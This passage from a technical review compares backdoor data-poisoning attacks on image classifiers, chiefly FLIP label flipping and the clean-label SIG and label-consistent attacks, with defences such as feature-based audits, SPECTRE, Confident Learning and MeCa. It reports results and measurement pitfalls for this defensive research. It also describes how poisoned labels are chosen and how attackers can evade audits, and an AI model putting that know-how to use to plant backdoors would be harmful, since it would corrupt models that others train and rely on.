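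2. The attacker searches for new labels for the original images, so that a gradient step on them moves the parameters almost as the triggered copies did.
3. The search gives each image a score for every class. The attacker changes the labels of the images for which a wrong class beats the right one by the widest margin.

The victim then trains on unaltered images, 3% of which have a wrong label. On CIFAR-10 that is 1,500 images, and the trained network assigned 99.8% of triggered trucks to "deer". A later replication measured 99.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, and with a trigger of only three altered pixels, the attack success rate was 29.9%.

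The choice of images matters more than the number of wrong labels. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer, they needed about ten times as many wrong labels to install a backdoor as they did with FLIP. Random flips and FLIP's flips can have the same noise transition matrix, so the matrix does not show what makes FLIP harmful.

FLIP's noise rates are much lower than those Co-teaching was designed to handle. In a version that makes the network classify dogs with the trigger as cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". About 28% of the dogs were therefore mislabelled, and about 23% of the images labelled "cat" were not cats. But a defender cannot find the trigger in the training images or crop it out, because the images do not contain it.

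### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied how a defender without a trusted set could find FLIP's wrong labels. They used audits, which give every image a suspicion score. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

The nearest-neighbour audit compares images by their features, the numbers a network computes from each image. For each image, it finds the 20 others with the most similar features, and the score is the share of these with a different label. The prototype audit averages the features of each class and measures how much better an image matches another class's average than its own class's. In the version used below, each average leaves out the fifth of the class furthest from it.

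Dey and Islam ran the same audits on features from three networks. The first was trained on the poisoned labels. The second was DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, which they used without further training. The third had the same design as the first but was trained on the correct labels. It served only as a control, because a real defender does not have those labels.

They measured detection partly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the attack from dog to cat, the nearest-neighbour audit had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.967 on DINOv2's and 0.995 on the control's.

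The poisoned network's features are nearly useless because training fitted them to the wrong labels. To classify a flipped dog as a cat, the network has to give it features like those of cats. Suppose 18 of the dog's 20 neighbours in DINOv2's features are labelled "dog". Its score, the share of neighbours with a different label, is a very suspicious 0.9. In the poisoned network's features, 19 of its 20 neighbours might be cats and other flipped dogs, all labelled "cat", and the score would be 0.05. Jha and colleagues had observed this movement of features towards the target class during training.

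The control rules out another explanation, that features learned from labels are generally bad for finding label errors, because the same kind of network gave the best features of all when trained with correct labels. Decoupling-based defence learns its features without labels for a similar reason.

A second measure, AUPRC, depends more on the top of the ranking, where the deletions happen. It averages the share of mislabelled images among those above the cut-off as the cut-off moves down the list. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here.

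| Audit | Features | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Poisoned network | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Nearest-neighbour | DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Nearest-neighbour | Control | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Prototype | Poisoned network | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Prototype | DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Prototype | Control | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two audits did equally poorly on the poisoned network's features. Better features helped both, and a larger version of DINOv2 raised the prototype audit's dog-to-cat result from 0.73 to 0.87.

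This advantage applies only to audits that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering, an older backdoor defence, ignores the labels within a class and looks for a small separate group of images. On dog to cat, its AUROC within the target class was 0.903 with the poisoned network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. It needs a network that has learned the backdoor, because learning the backdoor is what separates the small group from the rest of the class.

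### Ranking FLIP's images by loss

The audit that needs the least computation uses the loss of a network already trained on the poisoned data. It reached an AUROC of 0.893 on truck to deer and 0.757 on dog to cat. FLIP's images tended to have high losses even after training, as ordinary label errors do. A defender who followed Anti-Backdoor Learning at this stage would suspect the images with the lowest losses, when those with the highest losses were more likely to be poisoned.

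But many correctly labelled images had high losses too. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, a defender would have had to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images on truck to deer and 29,393 on dog to cat, more than half of the dataset. With the prototype audit on DINOv2's features, the defender would have had to delete only 69 and 2,082 correctly labelled images, respectively.

Co-teaching and iterative trimming might give different results, because they select images during training, when the network may not yet have fitted the flipped labels, whereas Dey and Islam ranked the losses after training had finished.

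### What deletion costs

Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP. Like spectral signatures, SPECTRE looks for images with unusual internal representations in a network trained on the poisoned data. It first robustly estimates how representations normally vary within each class, so that the poisoned images distort the comparison less.

Dey and Islam's version of SPECTRE had an ASR of 1.0% on the truck-to-deer backdoor, close to the published 1.7%. They then compared its cost with that of the prototype audit on DINOv2's features. The table gives averages over three training runs.

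| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE had no information about which class was the target, so it deleted a fifth of every class. On truck to deer, this was the smallest cut tried that caught 90% of the wrong labels, and it also deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images. On dog to cat, SPECTRE did not catch 90% even when it deleted half of every class.

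The comparison is closer if SPECTRE is given the target class. On dog to cat, it then flagged 82.8% of the wrong labels along with 1,739 correct ones, while the prototype audit flagged 90.0% along with 2,082 correct ones. Also, only a researcher can set the 90% cut-off, because finding it requires knowing which labels are wrong.

The attack success rates on dog to cat include some ordinary confusion, since a network trained on correct labels assigned 6.1% of triggered dogs to "cat", compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks to "deer". The prototype audit therefore removed the whole backdoor in one case and left a substantial part of it in the other.

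DINOv2 increased training compute by about 8%. SPECTRE roughly doubled it, because the defender has to train a network on the poisoned data before running SPECTRE on that network's representations.

### Confident Learning and misleading detection scores

Confident Learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is a standard method for finding label errors. It has four steps:

1. Divide the dataset into parts and train a classifier several times, leaving out a different part each time. Each image's class probabilities come from the classifier that did not train on it.
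2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all the images that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an image labelled "cat" as a probable dog if its probability for "dog" reaches the dog threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, choose the most probable one.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and remove the least plausible ones.

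If the threshold for "dog" is 0.80, an image labelled "cat" counts as a probable error when its probability for "dog" is 0.85, but not when it is 0.60. Each class has its own threshold because some classes are harder to classify than others. The table of counts, like a noise transition matrix, assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class.

Dey and Islam gave Confident Learning the DINOv2 features and let each audit delete the same number of images.

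| Audit | AUROC, dog to cat | AUPRC, dog to cat | ASR, dog to cat | AUPRC, truck to deer | ASR, truck to deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 0.614 | 8.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 0.584 | 51.3% |
| Prototype | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.976 | 0.2% |

On dog to cat, the prototype audit had the lowest AUROC of the three methods but left by far the lowest ASR. Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC, but its retrained network had 2.6 times the ASR of the prototype audit's.

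The first step of Confident Learning may be part of the problem. It trains a classifier on the other parts of the dataset so that the classifier cannot memorise the label being checked, but those parts still contain other labels that FLIP changed. If the examples with changed labels have something in common, the classifier can learn it and give the wrong label a high probability. Dey and Islam did not test this explanation.

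AUROC is misleading because it measures the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the top-ranked images. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 images are mislabelled and the defender deletes 2,500. Audit A ranks 1,100 of the mislabelled images first and the other 400 below a fifth of the correctly labelled ones. Audit B ranks 2,000 correctly labelled images first and all the mislabelled ones directly after them. B has the higher AUROC (0.959 compared with 0.947), but it leaves 1,000 mislabelled images in the data, while A leaves 400.

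FLIP can plant a backdoor with a few hundred wrong labels. In Jha and colleagues' experiments with trucks and deer, the attack success rate was 12.4% with 150 flipped labels, 54.9% with 300 and 87.2% with 500.

AUPRC correctly ranked the prototype audit first among the three, but it did not predict the size of the differences in ASR. On truck to deer, the nearest-neighbour audit and Confident Learning had similar AUPRCs, 0.614 and 0.584, but their ASRs were 8.6% and 51.3%. Researchers who compare defences therefore need to retrain a network on the images each defence keeps, and report the network's ASR and clean accuracy. Defenders in practice cannot measure ASR without the trigger, so they depend on such published tests or on trial attacks of their own.

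Dey and Islam also report smaller reversals between variants of the same audit, where a better AUPRC went with an ASR about three percentage points higher. These reversals are weak evidence because the figures come without a spread across runs, and the prototype audit's ASR had a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the three-run test on dog to cat. The gap of more than 40 points between Confident Learning and the prototype audit is much too large for variation between runs to explain.

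### Attackers who know the audit

An attacker who knows which audit the defender uses can choose label flips that the audit is unlikely to flag. Dey and Islam gave such an attacker the DINOv2 features and the defender's scoring code. The attacker chose the flips that FLIP rated most useful, but only from those with a suspicion score below a set limit.

This reversed the ranking of the audits. When the dog-to-cat attacker evaded the prototype audit, that audit found 1.4% of the flips, while the nearest-neighbour audit found 58.5% of them. The nearest-neighbour audit was also harder to evade. At the same limit, the attacker could place 579 flips below the prototype score but only five below the nearest-neighbour score.

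The reversal almost disappeared after retraining. In a test where each audit deleted 5% of the data, the attack designed to evade the prototype audit had an ASR of 24.2% with that audit and 22.2% with the nearest-neighbour audit, a difference too small to confirm with three runs. The nearest-neighbour audit had caught 45.0% of the flipped labels and the prototype audit 28.4%, so catching many more of them made little difference to the ASR.

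Deletion lowered the ASR of these evasive attacks by only four or five percentage points, but the attacks were already weak. Judging by the figures, their ASR was below 30% without a defence, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP, so an attacker who evaded the audit lost most of the backdoor's effectiveness.

The number of labels an attacker can flip inconspicuously depends on the two classes. Dey and Islam counted the source-class images that already had at least half of their DINOv2 neighbours in the target class, since relabelling these would raise little suspicion. They found 265 such images for dog to cat, but none for truck to deer. When they restricted the truck-to-deer attacker to flips of this kind, the ASR fell from 99.9% to 0.2%.

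The count was a rough guide to how well the prototype audit worked against ordinary FLIP. After the audit, the ASR was about 24% for each of the three pairs of classes with counts of 72, 82 and 265, and 0.2% for the one pair with a count of zero. Another 28 pairs in CIFAR-10 have a count of zero, but Dey and Islam did not train networks for them. A defender cannot compute the count on suspect data, because it requires the correct labels.

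The study covers only CIFAR-10, four pairs of classes, one network design, one working trigger and a poisoning rate of 3%, mostly with three runs per result. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, since a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features labels 96.3% of the images correctly. The audits might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images. A stronger attacker could also choose new labels to evade the audit, instead of only choosing which images to relabel. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, and they name relabelling, lower weights and noise-robust losses as the next defences to try.

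### Attacks without a wrong label

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images already have correct labels, so relabelling methods have nothing to correct and the noise transition matrix is the identity. If the target class is "cat", a nearest-neighbour audit on DINOv2's features would probably find each poisoned cat among other cats and therefore not flag it. The agreement test in meta-reweighting keeps such images for the same reason.

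A network can usually recognise a cat without the trigger, so learning the trigger lowers the loss only a little. Some attackers therefore make the cat harder to recognise. The label-consistent attack, by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, changes the pixels slightly to mislead a classifier, then adds the trigger, which becomes the easier way to predict "cat".

Selection can still work, but only if the network learns the poisoned images at a different speed from the others, or with different confidence. The direction of the difference is hard to predict for the label-consistent attack, because the altered pixels should keep the loss high at first, but the trigger should lower the loss quickly once the network has learned to recognise it.

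Zhao and Wressnegger included this attack in their 2026 comparison and poisoned half of the target class, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The table shows the ASR of this attack against each defence, next to the average ASR of the seven dirty-label attacks against the same defence.

| Defence | Label-consistent, CIFAR-10 | Dirty-label average, CIFAR-10 | Label-consistent, GTSRB | Dirty-label average, GTSRB |
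|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 1.5% | 29.0% | 7.5% | 64.8% |
| DBD | 3.9% | 32.2% | 0.5% | 43.9% |
| V&B | 1.1% | 24.4% | 13.0% | 72.7% |
| Harvey | 0.5% | 17.4% | 1.0% | 29.1% |
| ASD | 1.3% | 9.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Nearly every defence did much better against the clean-label attack than it did on average against dirty-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection kept images for their high cumulative entropy, and none of those images were poisoned. The network had therefore become confident about the poisoned images early, despite the altered pixels.

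There were no wrong labels, so DBD cannot have succeeded by removing them. It more likely succeeded because the features it learns without labels already identify most cats, which leaves little for the trigger to add. Its results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points across runs.

These good results come from a single attack that poisons half of a class, which gives the network many examples from which to learn the trigger quickly. Zhao and Wressnegger left this attack out of their Tiny-ImageNet tests because it did not work on that dataset. They also did not test other clean-label attacks, such as Narcissus.

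### Mellivora Capensis and the SIG attack

A second clean-label attack, SIG, overlays a wave pattern on images of the target class. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, tested their defence, MeCa, against it. MeCa exploits the unusual stability of predictions for triggered images in four steps:

1. MeCa trains a network on all the data, replaces a random patch of each image with a disturbance calculated to raise the loss, and measures how much the prediction changes.
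2. It treats the images with the largest changes as clean and makes the network unlearn them by gradient ascent. It then trains on the remaining images and repeats the process with a larger clean group each time. The network becomes worse at ordinary classification but keeps the backdoor.
3. It keeps the images that this network misclassifies, on the assumption that they are clean, and trains a new network on them.
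4. It relabels the rejected images with the new network's predictions and adds them back.

The results below come from before the fourth step, which could restore the attacker's examples under SIG, as pseudo-labels can in any clean-label attack. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | MeCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 86.3% / 96.4% | 83.4% / 16.9% | 0.0% / 74.0% |
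| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 84.7% | 48.4% / 85.9% | 2.6% / 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.0% / 54.4% | 90.6% / 63.0% | 1.1% / 57.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.8% / 36.5% | 78.9% / 26.3% | 0.0% / 38.6% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning failed on all four datasets, although it had nearly eliminated the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. Pu and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.8, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger used 0.5, so either the trigger or the settings could explain the difference in results. Either way, success against one clean-label attack does not guarantee success against another.

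Pu and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 5%, but a clean-label attack with one target class cannot poison that much of CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, where a single class makes up only 1% and 0.5% of the data respectively. The 5% may instead refer to a share of the target class. The undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also almost ten percentage points lower than in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests with the same design, so the apparent gain in accuracy from MeCa is weak evidence of a real improvement.

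On Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, MeCa lowered clean accuracy by more than 22 percentage points. Its ASR there was exactly zero, which is suspicious because ordinary errors alone, if spread evenly, should give a network with 74% accuracy an ASR of about 3%. The third step may have discarded most of the genuine target-class images. A network with a strong backdoor may predict the target class very often, and it would then classify those images correctly and mark them as poisoned. The final network would rarely predict the target class, which would lower both the ASR and the clean accuracy. Its accuracy on clean target-class images would show whether this happened.
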